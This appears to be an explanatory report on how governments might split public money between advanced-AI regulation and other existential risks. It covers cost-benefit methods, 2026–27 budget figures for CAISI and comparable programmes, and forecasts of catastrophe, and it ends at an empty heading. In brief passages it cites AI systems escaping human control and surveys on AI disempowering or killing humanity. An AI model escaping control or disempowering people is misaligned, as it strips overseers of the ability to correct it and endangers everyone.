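# How much public money should go to regulating advanced AI compared with other existential risks

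## The decision and the terms it needs

Governments spend public money to lower the chance of disasters that could kill a large part of humanity or permanently end its prospects. The money pays for vaccines, disease surveillance, arms control, telescopes that search for asteroids and, more recently, work on advanced AI. Advanced AI here means today's most capable general-purpose AI systems and their expected successors. A finance ministry or legislature has to decide how much to spend on all these dangers together, what share of that total should go to regulating advanced AI, and whether taxpayers or the companies that build the systems should pay.

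The three answers can diverge. A legislature might find that its country spends far too little on protection against catastrophes and still give AI regulation a small share, because the same money buys more safety elsewhere. It might also build a large AI regulator and recover the whole cost through user fees, which regulated companies pay towards the cost of their regulator. AI regulation would then make up a large share of the effort while using almost no tax money.

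A single body seldom decides how to divide public money between AI regulation and other existential risks. In the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, Congress told the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk with sixteen groups of officials, from NASA and the Geological Survey to the Treasury and the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A budget committee that hears from such bodies one at a time can judge every request on its merits without ever comparing the value of an asteroid telescope with that of an AI inspector.

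### The competing risks

Congress also gave examples of these dangers: nuclear war, severe pandemics, abrupt and drastic climate change, supervolcanoes, asteroid or comet impacts, and threats from emerging technologies. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, by the US research institute RAND, covers the same list but replaces emerging technologies with artificial intelligence.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes four ways advanced AI could do harm: people could deliberately use it to cause mass harm, companies and armies could deploy unsafe systems for fear of falling behind, accidents could happen inside the organisations that build AI, and systems could escape human control.

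An engineered pandemic would begin with a pathogen that someone had altered to spread more easily, kill more often or resist treatment. The pathogen could leak from a laboratory, or an attacker could release it.

A nuclear war would kill people through blast, fire and radiation, and perhaps later through hunger. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, Shulman and Thornley cite research suggesting that smoke from burning cities would lower temperatures and rainfall enough to kill most crops, though they note that other researchers doubt the effect would be so severe.

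Asteroid impacts and very large volcanic eruptions are the natural dangers on the list. Either could throw enough material into the upper atmosphere to chill the planet and ruin harvests for years.

Extreme climate change means warming, or an abrupt climate shift, far worse than governments usually plan for. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) repeats the economist Martin Weitzman's point that most of the economic loss from climate change may come from catastrophic damage that has only a small chance of happening.

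These headings overlap, which makes it hard to divide money among them. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside count AI-assisted bioterrorism as an AI risk and recommend better biosecurity against it. An analyst who lists the same attack under both AI and pandemics counts it twice. The benefits overlap too. A rule that stops an AI model from helping people design pathogens reduces the risk of a pandemic, and a good vaccine programme makes one kind of AI misuse less deadly.

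### AI regulation, safety research and defences

AI regulation means binding rules on advanced AI and the work of applying them. Under a full scheme, a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) would register with a public body, test its models for dangerous abilities, open its work to auditors and report serious incidents. The public body would check all this and penalise companies that broke the rules. Hendrycks and colleagues propose several such measures, including safety regulations, outside audits and limits on access to the most dangerous models. They would also make developers legally liable for the damage their systems cause. Liability is a borderline case of regulation because courts apply it after the harm and it needs hardly any regulator.

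Publicly funded safety research aims to make AI systems less likely to cause harm. Unlike regulation, it compels nobody, because the government funds it through grants. Shulman and Thornley give two examples: alignment research, which tries to ensure that even very powerful systems do what people intend, and interpretability research, which tries to explain how neural networks arrive at their behaviour. Capability research, by contrast, aims to make AI systems more powerful. The two can overlap, because understanding a system better can help its developer both control it and improve it. Hendrycks and colleagues say one failing of AI organisations is that they may not know how to improve safety reliably faster than general capabilities.

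Regulation also depends on research. An inspector can enforce a safety test only after somebody has invented one that works, so a government that funds inspectors but neglects the science may get a well-staffed agency with little to measure. A government that funds the science but neglects enforcement could just as easily end up with excellent tests that no company has to run.

Defences limit the damage once a danger has appeared, or warn of it early. Examples include vaccines, protective equipment, shelters and monitoring wastewater for new pathogens. Some defences help against more than one danger, which AI regulation mostly does not. Stored food, for instance, is useful after both a nuclear war and a giant eruption. Shulman and Thornley treat refuges built to help survivors restart civilisation separately, because these do little for most people alive today but a great deal for humanity's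 later prospects. They think governments should fund such refuges as far as present citizens are willing to pay for them, and they defend vaccines and similar measures on the ordinary ground that they save the lives of people alive today.

### The regulator's budget and the costs it imposes

The regulator's budget is what it costs to run the public bodies that test, supervise and enforce. Imposed cost is the burden regulation places on everyone else: compliance work inside companies, products that reach the market late, and benefits people lose when a product never arrives. Shulman and Thornley warn of this last loss, writing that very cautious regulation of technology could deprive people of consumer goods and cures for diseases.

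A regulator's budget can differ enormously from the costs its rules impose on others. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agency costs $100 million a year to run. Its testing rule costs developers $1 billion a year in staff time and computing, and delays a medical product, which costs patients another $500 million a year. The imposed cost is then $1.5 billion a year, so a legislator who looks only at the budget will badly underestimate what the policy costs. Now suppose that the rule also prevents, on average, one $10 billion accident every five years. That benefit is worth $2 billion a year, more than the policy's total cost of $1.6 billion, so a legislator who called the agency a burden after looking only at the imposed cost would also be wrong.

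The agency's budget and the costs it imposes can move in opposite directions. If the legislature halves the agency's funding and leaves the testing rule in force, it saves $50 million, but the remaining staff take longer over each review, which increases delays. A larger budget might save several times the added funding by speeding up decisions, or it might equally fund more rules. Nobody can tell which from a single figure that combines the two kinds of cost.

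Putting public spending and imposed costs in separate columns also has practical advantages. Spending on a vaccine stockpile appears almost entirely in the public accounts, but most of the cost of an AI rule may fall outside them, so comparing budgets alone makes regulation look cheaper than it is. Counting imposed costs for AI but not for other risks creates the opposite bias, since laboratory safety rules, for example, also impose costs. User fees can lead to double counting. If developers cover the agency's $100 million through a fee, the same $100 million appears in both the agency's accounts and the companies', although society has paid it only once.

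Governments already have methods for separating regulation's costs and benefits to society from its effect on public budgets. *The Costs and Benefits of Federal Regulations* (2003), by the White House budget office (OMB), was produced under a US law that requires an estimate of the annual costs and benefits of federal rules and paperwork, in total, by agency and by major rule. These figures are separate from the money Congress grants agencies to spend. In Britain, HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the finance ministry's manual for judging proposals, covers both regulation and spending. Under it, officials calculate one return for society as a whole and another for the public sector.

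### Existential and global catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys its long-term prospects. Shulman and Thornley point out that a disaster from which humanity recovers does not qualify, even if the recovery takes many millennia. Hendrycks and colleagues include permanent dystopia as well as extinction, meaning a world in which people survive without any hope of a better society. The U.S. Code defines existential risk more narrowly, as the risk of human extinction only. Most writers on the subject would therefore count a world under the permanent rule of hostile AI systems as an existential catastrophe, though it falls outside the definition in American law.

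A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large part of humanity, but sources set different thresholds. Shulman and Thornley require at least 5 billion deaths. Congress set no number, and its definition covers events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". A pandemic that killed one billion people would surely meet the statutory definition but fall far short of Shulman and Thornley's. Two published probabilities of "global catastrophe" may therefore describe different events, so anyone comparing them has to check the thresholds first.

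The distinction between global and existential catastrophes affects how much to spend on prevention because the losses differ. Any global catastrophe kills people who are alive when it happens. An existential catastrophe also prevents future generations from existing, and people disagree deeply about how great a loss that is. A ministry can assign a conventional monetary value to the deaths, but there is no agreed value for the loss of future generations.

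### Pricing a small reduction in risk

Cost-benefit analysis compares a policy's costs and benefits in money. For policies that save lives, the standard measure of the benefit is the value of a statistical life, which is the total amount a group of people would pay for small reductions in their own risk of death that together prevent one death on average.

If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying from some hazard this year, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. The value of a statistical life in this group is therefore $10 million. The Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) uses the same rate of $1,000 for a 1-in-10,000 risk. EPA, the US environmental regulator, reaches the same total with 100,000 people who would pay $100 each, and adds that the figure is not what anyone would pay to save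 a particular person from certain death.

Economists infer these payments mainly from behaviour, above all the extra wages workers demand for dangerous jobs, and sometimes from surveys. The official figure rises with prices and incomes. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), in the version in effect since March 2026, sets it at $14.2 million for analyses with a 2025 base year.

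The value of a statistical life assumes that people will pay twice as much to avoid twice the risk. The Department of Transportation warns that this assumption fails once the payment takes up a substantial part of a person's yearly income. At $1,000 for each 1-in-10,000 risk, someone would have to pay $100,000 to remove a 1-in-100 risk, and most people don't have that much. The measure therefore suits policies that slightly reduce everyone's risk. Multiplying $10 million by the number of people alive is a poor way to price human extinction.

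Analysts must also decide whose lives to count. HM Treasury defines social value as value to residents of the United Kingdom. This definition is a poor fit for global catastrophes, because a country that pays to prevent one also protects many people abroad, whom the definition excludes.

Discounting converts future costs and benefits into what they are worth today, which HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* calls their "present value". At a yearly rate *r*, an amount *B* that arrives in *t* years has a present value of *B* / (1 + *r*)^*t*. OIRA's *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*, a guide from the White House office that reviews federal rules, uses a 7% rate, so a cost of $200 million counts as $187 million if it starts one year later and $163 million if it starts three years later.

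The choice of discount rate matters little over a few years but can decide the whole analysis over a century, because a benefit of $1,000 a hundred years from now is worth about $52 today at 3% and little more than $1 at 7%. Shulman and Thornley report that US agencies are instructed to use both rates. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the White House budget office issued new guidance on regulatory analysis in 2023, then withdrew it in February 2025 and restored the 2003 version. In Britain, HM Treasury's *Green Book Discount Rate Review 2026* followed complaints from several stakeholders about the official approach. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* rejects ordinary rates for questions of human survival and starts from zero on the grounds that people of every generation count equally, which is an ethical position that market data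 cannot confirm or refute.

### Marginal and average return

The average return on a programme is the total risk reduction it has achieved divided by the total money spent on it. The marginal return is the risk reduction bought by the next unit of money. Budget decisions depend on the marginal return, but the average is usually easier to find.

In an invented example, the first billion dollars for vaccines prevents 1,000 deaths and the second prevents 200, an average of 600 per billion. Laboratory safety has received one billion dollars, which prevents 400 deaths, and another billion would prevent 300. The next billion should go to laboratory safety, even though vaccines have the better average, because a third billion for vaccines would probably prevent fewer than 200 deaths.

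Returns on spending usually diminish because the best projects tend to get money first, and for some risks they fall to zero. The mitigable share of a risk is the largest fraction of it that any amount of spending could remove. If that share is small, even a very likely catastrophe can deserve only a modest budget.

HM Treasury states in its *Green Book Review 2025 one year on* that it does not allocate funds by simply ranking projects with different objectives by their benefit-cost ratios. Its officials must also weigh effects that cannot be valued in money, the uncertainty of the estimates, and who gains and who loses. Because existential risks are so poorly understood, decisions about funding work on them depend heavily on judgement.

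### The order of the steps

The analyst first needs to know how much governments already spend on each risk, because the value of an additional dollar depends on how much has already been spent. The next step is to estimate how likely each catastrophe is and how far additional spending would reduce that likelihood. For AI regulation, the analyst must also include the costs that regulation imposes before judging whether the risk reduction is worth it.

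With those figures, a ministry can set a total and divide it. Each choice affects the other, because the amount worth spending overall depends on how good the best remaining uses are, so a careful ministry will revise both more than once. Last, it decides who funds the regulator and who funds the safety measures that the regulator's rules require companies to take.

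## What governments spend now against each risk

In 2026 people quoted budgets of anywhere from $10 million to $100 million for the main US office on advanced AI, largely because they were quoting different stages of the budget process. The president sends Congress a request. Congress may pass an authorisation, which limits how much an agency may receive but provides no money, and an appropriation, which provides the money. If Congress hasn't passed appropriations by the start of the fiscal year on 1 October, it usually passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps agencies running at roughly the previous year's level.

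### The American centre for AI testing

That office is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests the most capable AI models and develops ways to measure what they can do. It is part of NIST, the federal standards and measurement institute in the Department of Commerce. The Biden administration set it up as the AI Safety Institute, and the government has renamed it twice since. *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), a client briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, gives the newest name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Budget papers from earlier in 2026 use CAISI.

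CAISI received $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. That figure is a ceiling, because the funding agreement, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, gives NIST "no less than" $55 million for AI research and measurement, of which "up to" $10 million is for work through CAISI. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), from NIST's own budget office, uses a slightly higher base of $11.0 million for CAISI.

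Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts CAISI's funding for the year at about $15 million. That includes part of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading agencies' computer systems. MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* (2026) reports that the fund has favoured full repayment since May 2025. If CAISI has to repay the whole loan, the loan brings its spending forward without adding to it, so $10 million, the figure without the loan, better reflects what Congress has committed.

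The White House's fiscal 2027 request would raise CAISI's funding to $28.0 million and cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. CAISI's share of laboratory funding would rise from 1.3% to 3.8%. The House Appropriations Committee approved its own version of the Commerce bill by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May (House Appropriations Committee, *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). That version gives the laboratories $725.4 million, slightly less than the White House requested.

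The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its text on 12 November. Its summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST but no separate figure for CAISI.

Congress had passed no regular spending bill for fiscal 2027 when the year began. The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026), citing the Congressional Research Service, describes a stopgap that funds military construction until 11 December 2026, largely at fiscal 2026 levels. If the same terms cover the Commerce Department, CAISI still has about $10 million. According to Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending panel said Congress still had to settle the overall totals, and the White House was already asking for exemptions in the next stopgap. The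 fiscal 2026 figure therefore remains the latest that Congress has enacted.

A separate bill, H.R. 9363, would write CAISI into law and authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House Science Committee approved it unanimously in June. Its sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, called the sum "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, which the committee lists as withdrawn. Obernolte told colleagues that nobody could yet know how much CAISI needed. Transformer also cites House rules that stop a bill from authorising more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, which was $20 million. The bill's figure is $8 million below the White House's request.

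Obernolte told a House hearing in July that the true need would be "closer to $100 million a year". A wider AI bill that he helped write would provide that amount each year from 2027 to 2029, and Republicans hope to pass it before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). The figure is one legislator's judgement rather than a costed plan, and he has been open about its uncertainty.

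Many people agree with him that $10 million is too little. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, told the July hearing that CAISI could use more resources, because it competes for staff with companies that pay far better. In April, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, wrote to House appropriators asking them to raise funding for NIST and CAISI, but did not name an amount. AI safety organisations, the software company Workday and a software industry association co-signed the letter.

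CAISI also has problems beyond funding. In April the White House removed one director after four days, Transformer reports, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of AI models. The next director resigned after three months, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported in July. By November CAISI still had no permanent head and its staff were reporting to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). H.R. 9363 would also cap the number of technical experts CAISI could hire. Obernolte proposed an amendment to lift the cap, then withdrew that one too.

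### Britain and the European Union

Transformer reported in July 2026 that the UK AI Security Institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. That would put the British budget at just under $60 million if the comparison uses CAISI's $10 million appropriation, or just under $90 million if it uses the $15 million that includes the loan. The higher estimate is more likely because the same article uses the $15 million figure. Either way, the British institute has up to twice as much money per employee, which matters in a field where salaries are a large part of the cost.

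The British institute has no direct regulatory powers either, though its work informs other agencies' rules and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, comes closest of the three to being a full regulator because it supervises general-purpose AI models under a binding law, the EU's AI Act. Its budget should therefore be counted as spending on regulation, and most of the American and British money as spending on testing and research.

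### Pandemics and nuclear war

US spending against pandemics is hard to isolate because several departments share the work of stockpiling vaccines and drugs, monitoring outbreaks, funding research and supporting state health services. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* recommends $209.9 billion in base discretionary funding for the main health spending bill in fiscal 2027. That total covers "public health and preparedness" alongside early learning, biomedical research and workforce development, so it is not a useful measure of pandemic spending.

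The Biological Weapons Convention has a small support unit in Geneva and no inspectors. Nuclear treaties have far more institutional support, including the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. Governments jointly fund both the support unit and the IAEA, so adding the IAEA's budget to national budgets counts the same money twice unless the analyst first subtracts national contributions.

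The U.S. National Nuclear Security Administration both maintains the country's warheads and works to stop nuclear material from spreading. Its money comes through the Energy Department, which would receive $54.2 billion under the Senate's draft spending bill for fiscal 2027, according to Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House on NNSA*. Only part of that sum relates to preventing nuclear war.

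Spending on missile defence is easier to identify in budgets. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* describes a Senate defence bill of nearly $1.1 trillion for fiscal 2027. The bill includes $9.4 billion for Golden Dome, a planned missile shield, and $35.6 billion for air and missile defence capabilities. Many of these defences would also be useful in wars that involve no nuclear missiles.

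### Asteroids and climate

NASA's largest current project against asteroids is NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that will search for objects whose orbits bring them near Earth. The House committee's fiscal 2027 bill sets aside at least $283.7 million for it, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027*. Another $20 million would go to OSIRIS-APEX, a spacecraft on its way to study the asteroid Apophis. That mission could be classed as planetary defence or ordinary science, but the sum is too small for this to matter much.

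The NEO Surveyor telescope would get about 28 times what CAISI received in fiscal 2026. The comparison is imperfect because a telescope is a construction project whose yearly cost should fall sharply after launch, whereas a testing centre has to pay its staff every year. Using NASA's whole budget would be more misleading, since most of it pays for things like Moon missions. The House committee approved $24.4 billion for the agency, about 86 times the amount for NEO Surveyor.

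It is hard to decide what counts as spending on climate risk. For fiscal 2026 Congress gave the weather and oceans agency NOAA $224 million for climate research, according to a summary by the Senate Appropriations Committee. That sum includes $32 million to help coastal communities withstand damage. Eos' *Science Escapes Largest Cuts in Latest Budget Bills* (2026) puts funding for federal energy efficiency and renewable power programmes at $3.1 billion in the same year. These programmes reduce the chance of extreme warming by lowering emissions, but governments also fund them to cut energy bills and air pollution. Governments spend hardly any climate money specifically on the extreme outcomes that would count as a global catastrophe.

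### The figures side by side

The table gives the year of each sum and its stage in the budget process, because the fiscal 2027 figures are still proposals. It also includes the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that enforces US export controls. Congress gave the bureau $235 million for fiscal 2026, according to another summary by the Senate Appropriations Committee, and the Senate's new bill would raise that by about three quarters.

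| Risk | Programme | Amount | Year and stage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI | CAISI | up to $10 million | fiscal 2026, enacted | Federal Budget IQ |
| Advanced AI | CAISI | $28.0 million | fiscal 2027, request | Gates and Szakal |
| Advanced AI | CAISI under H.R. 9363 | $20 million a year | fiscal 2027–2032, authorisation not yet law | Roll Call |
| Advanced AI | UK AI Security Institute | just under $60 million or $90 million | July 2026, inferred from a ratio | Transformer |
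| Advanced AI, in part | US export control bureau | $235 million | fiscal 2026, enacted | Senate Appropriations Committee |
| Advanced AI, in part | US export control bureau | $414.2 million | fiscal 2027, Senate bill | Senate Appropriations Committee |
| Asteroids | NEO Surveyor | at least $283.7 million | fiscal 2027, House bill | SpacePolicyOnline |
| Nuclear war, in part | Golden Dome | $9.4 billion | fiscal 2027, Senate bill | MeriTalk |
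| Climate change | NOAA climate research | $224 million | fiscal 2026, enacted | Senate Appropriations Committee |
| Climate change | Energy efficiency and renewables | $3.1 billion | fiscal 2026, enacted | Eos |

The table has no amounts for US biodefence, nuclear non-proliferation, the IAEA, the Biological Weapons Convention or the EU AI Office, so readers cannot use it to work out what share of all spending against existential risks goes to AI. The missing pandemic figures are the most serious gap, because preventing engineered pandemics is one of the main alternative uses of the same money.

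### What counts as spending against a risk

Even an analyst with every budget would have to decide what spending to include, and that decision can matter more than the budgets themselves. The next table uses American figures from the table above, plus NIST's $55 million for all its AI research. It mixes fiscal 2026 and 2027 and leaves out pandemics, so its shares illustrate only the effect of classification.

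| What the analyst counts | AI money | Total | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, NEO Surveyor and NOAA climate research | $10 million | $518 million | 2% |
| The same, with all NIST's AI research and the export control bureau in place of CAISI alone | $290 million | $798 million | 36% |
| The same, plus energy efficiency and renewables | $290 million | $3.9 billion | 7% |
| The same, plus Golden Dome | $290 million | $13.3 billion | 2% |

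The budgets are the same in every row, but AI's share is 2% in the first, 36% in the second and 2% in the third. Someone could defend using the first row to argue that AI gets very little money, or the second to argue that it already gets plenty.

The AI figures depend first on whether safety research counts as regulation. Regulation has to be binding, and Transformer points out that no federal body or frontier developer is legally required to act on CAISI's findings. On a strict reading, then, CAISI's $10 million belongs under testing and research, not regulation. Some of it may not belong under safety either, because three of the five focus areas that NIST (2026) lists for CAISI are about adoption and competition: the spread of AI through the US economy, the adoption of American AI abroad, and competition with China. The other two are secure deployment and the protection of American AI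 from adversaries.

Most of the export control bureau's work has nothing to do with AI models, which is a good reason to leave it out. However, the administration used export controls in 2026 to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence on that decision. Because the decision was binding, part of the bureau's $235 million fits the term "AI regulation" better than anything CAISI spends. The size of that part depends on how many of the bureau's staff work on AI, which can't be determined from the budget total.

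For nuclear war, the main choice is whether to count deterrence, meaning the weapons a country keeps so that others will not attack it. Supporters argue that deterrence has prevented war between nuclear powers and is therefore the largest programme against nuclear catastrophe. Critics answer that the weapons are themselves the danger, so it would be perverse to count them as protection. Both could be partly right, because an arsenal may make war less likely but far more deadly if it comes. Either way, the figures for deterrence and missile defence are so large that they should be listed separately. If the total included the whole Senate defence bill, the AI share would fall below 0.03%, even with export controls included.

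Public health spending protects against biological catastrophes to varying degrees. A laboratory that tracks influenza every winter would help to spot an engineered virus, and a hospital bed is useful in any pandemic. Counting all of this spending would add hundreds of billions of dollars of ordinary care and obscure the amount spent on programmes specifically for biological catastrophes, but leaving it all out would make a country with a strong health service look as exposed as a country with none.

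One workable test is whether a government would still spend the money if the catastrophic risk disappeared. It would still run hospitals and insulate houses but would have little reason to build NEO Surveyor. The test keeps spending on ordinary services from dominating the comparison, but it oddly counts nuclear weapons as spending against nuclear risk, because a government would hardly need them without nuclear danger. It also leaves out the real protection that a country gets as a by-product of other spending. A careful ministry would keep two totals, one for dedicated programmes and one for everything that helps, and would compare risks only within the same total.

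### Private money

Companies and philanthropists also pay for AI safety, which affects how much public money adds. If a frontier developer already runs a test, a public body that repeats it achieves little, although it may find mistakes or report results the company would rather keep quiet. Company spending is likely to grow. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that the companies that signed an accord with the White House in September promised to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and that an independent committee is due to meet by 31 January 2027. The accord is voluntary, however, and a company under commercial pressure can cut its safety team more easily than it can escape a law. Philanthropic money fills other gaps, such as research and policy work. One such funder, Coefficient Giving, is also the main backer of Transformer,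 which is relevant when Transformer argues for a bigger CAISI. There is some evidence that public testers find things companies miss. Transformer notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's own documents on recent models list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI.

### The comparison with the technology companies

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to figures the Financial Times compiled after their first-quarter results. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) describes the wider surge in AI investment. The four companies planned to spend $72,500 for every dollar of CAISI's $10 million.

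The ratio is not enough to show that CAISI is underfunded, although advocates of a larger regulator are bound to cite it. The $725 billion pays for data centres, chips and other long-lived equipment around the world, some of which serves ordinary cloud customers. CAISI's budget mostly has to pay for people and tests. The amount of testing depends on how many advanced models appear, how dangerous they might be and how long each takes to examine. If a company doubled its spending on buildings but released the same models, inspectors would have about as much work as before.

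The ratio also doesn't show how much public spending would be enough. Raising CAISI's budget tenfold, to Obernolte's $100 million, would still leave $7,250 of company spending for each public dollar, which sounds almost as lopsided. Asteroids have no equivalent figure because no industry creates the risk, so the ratio can't be used to divide money between AI and asteroids.

Private investment does raise some of the regulator's costs. It pushes up the salaries that CAISI must compete with, as Kratsios told Congress, and larger models can take more computing power to test. A budget official could estimate both costs directly from what qualified testers earn and how much computing each test needs, without using the $725 billion figure.

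The federal government's other AI funding is a fairer comparison, because the money comes from the same source. In July 2026 the United States pledged $5 billion to promote AI in government-backed science (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The administration has also requested $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure within its defence plans. The $5 billion pledge alone is 500 times CAISI's annual appropriation. The government has put more money into promoting AI than into addressing its risks, though this doesn't show that the balance is wrong.

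## How likely each catastrophe is

Spending $10 million a year on testing AI would be far too little if advanced AI had a one-in-ten chance of ending humanity this century, but defensible if the chance were one in a million. Forecasters have given both estimates. Much of their disagreement is real, but some of it arises because they are estimating the chances of different events over different periods.

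The best-known estimates come from *The Precipice* (2020) by the philosopher Toby Ord. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the following hundred years at 10% from AI, about 3% from engineered pandemics, 0.1% each from nuclear war and climate change, 0.01% each from natural pandemics and supervolcanoes, and one in a million from asteroids and comets together. Ord offered these as rough judgements that could easily be three times too high or too low.

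### Records, near-misses and arguments

Asteroid impacts have the most reliable estimates. Astronomers estimate from counts of craters and observed objects that a body a kilometre wide strikes Earth roughly once in 500,000 years, or about a 0.02% chance per century. They have found more than nine in ten of the near-Earth asteroids that large, and none of those poses a threat in the next hundred years, so today's risk is lower than the long-run average.

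The historical record is less useful for estimating the chance of extreme pandemics, because researchers have to extrapolate from smaller ones. The influenza of 1918, the worst outbreak of the last century, killed perhaps 50 million people, around 3% of everyone alive, which is far short of a global catastrophe on most definitions.

The historical record on engineered pandemics is fragmentary. Shulman and Thornley point to laboratory leaks, twentieth-century bioweapons programmes, and Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to use biological agents but lacked the expertise. They add that some diseases spread almost everywhere and others kill nearly every untreated patient, and they see no strong reason why an engineered disease could not do both. This evidence shows that the danger is possible but does not measure its likelihood, so the estimates come from polls and forecasts. In 2008 the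 median participant at a conference on global catastrophes gave a 10% chance that an engineered pandemic would kill at least a billion people before 2100, and a 2% chance that one would cause extinction. Forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, imply a 7.6% chance that, before 2100, an engineered pathogen will cut the world's population by at least a tenth within a five-year period.

Analysts can estimate the risk of nuclear war from near-misses by multiplying how often crises like the one over Cuba in 1962 arise by the chance that such a crisis ends in war. Martin Hellman used this method to put the annual risk of a nuclear war between the United States and Russia starting this way at between 0.02% and 0.5%. Luisa Rodriguez combined the estimates of experts and skilled forecasters and got 0.38% a year for any nuclear war between the two countries.

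Published estimates of the risk of nuclear war agree less closely than Shulman and Thornley suggest when they describe Ord's figure, 5% for full-scale war over a century, as roughly in line with the others. At a constant annual risk, Rodriguez's 0.38% a year comes to 32% over a century, and Hellman's range comes to 2% to 39%. Part of the gap comes from definitions, because a nuclear war need not be full-scale. Metaculus gives an 11% chance of "thermonuclear war" before 2070, but its definition includes a war in which two countries each detonate 50 sizeable weapons outside their own territory. A ministry that uses Ord's 5% is therefore using a fairly low estimate that covers only a very destructive kind of war.

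Even a full-scale nuclear war would probably leave survivors who could rebuild, so Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at only a fiftieth of the chance of the war itself. But famine after a nuclear war between the United States and Russia would kill 5.5 billion people on average, according to Rodriguez. Shulman's estimate is lower but still in the billions.

RAND concluded in a 2024 assessment for the US government that global catastrophic risk had risen in recent years and would probably keep rising over the coming decade. A budget office can't calculate expected deaths from that trend alone, because it also needs the probability of each catastrophe.

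AI has no comparable record, so estimates of its risk rest on arguments and on asking people. Ord multiplied two judgements, a 50% chance that someone builds human-level AI by 2120 and a 20% chance that this leads to existential catastrophe, to get 10%. Someone who keeps his 20% but now thinks human-level AI is almost certain by 2120 would get nearly 20%. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith reasoned through a longer chain of steps and put the existential risk from advanced AI before 2070 above 10%.

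### What AI researchers answer

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It published its latest survey in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 answers remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. The median estimate of the chance that AI leads to extinction or a similar disaster was 10%, and the mean was 18.3%.

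*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes the question from the 2023 round, which asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". That wording includes futures in which everyone survives under the control of machines, and it sets no end date. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute dropped the distinction between extinction and disempowerment in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), where he described the median view as something like a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all".

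Respondents' views probably didn't change sharply between 2023 and 2024, even though the median doubled from 5% to 10%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that in 2023 between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to such outcomes, depending on the question. In the 2024 round, 51% did. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when the share answering at least 10% rises slightly past half. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

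The mean is much higher than the median because some researchers gave very high figures, with about a quarter putting the chance at 25% or more. A ministry should use the mean if it considers every respondent equally credible, because expected losses rise in proportion to probability, but it has a reason to prefer the median if it distrusts the extreme answers.

It is unclear how much researchers know about this. In the same survey, they expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but expected the automation of every occupation only by 2098. The two forecasts seem inconsistent. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns about framing effects like this one in expert surveys, and about selection effects. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to how AI Impacts framed the extinction question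 in the 2023 round. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led critics to underrate the method. Even a well-run survey measures only what researchers believe about an event that none of them has seen.

### Forecasters and insiders

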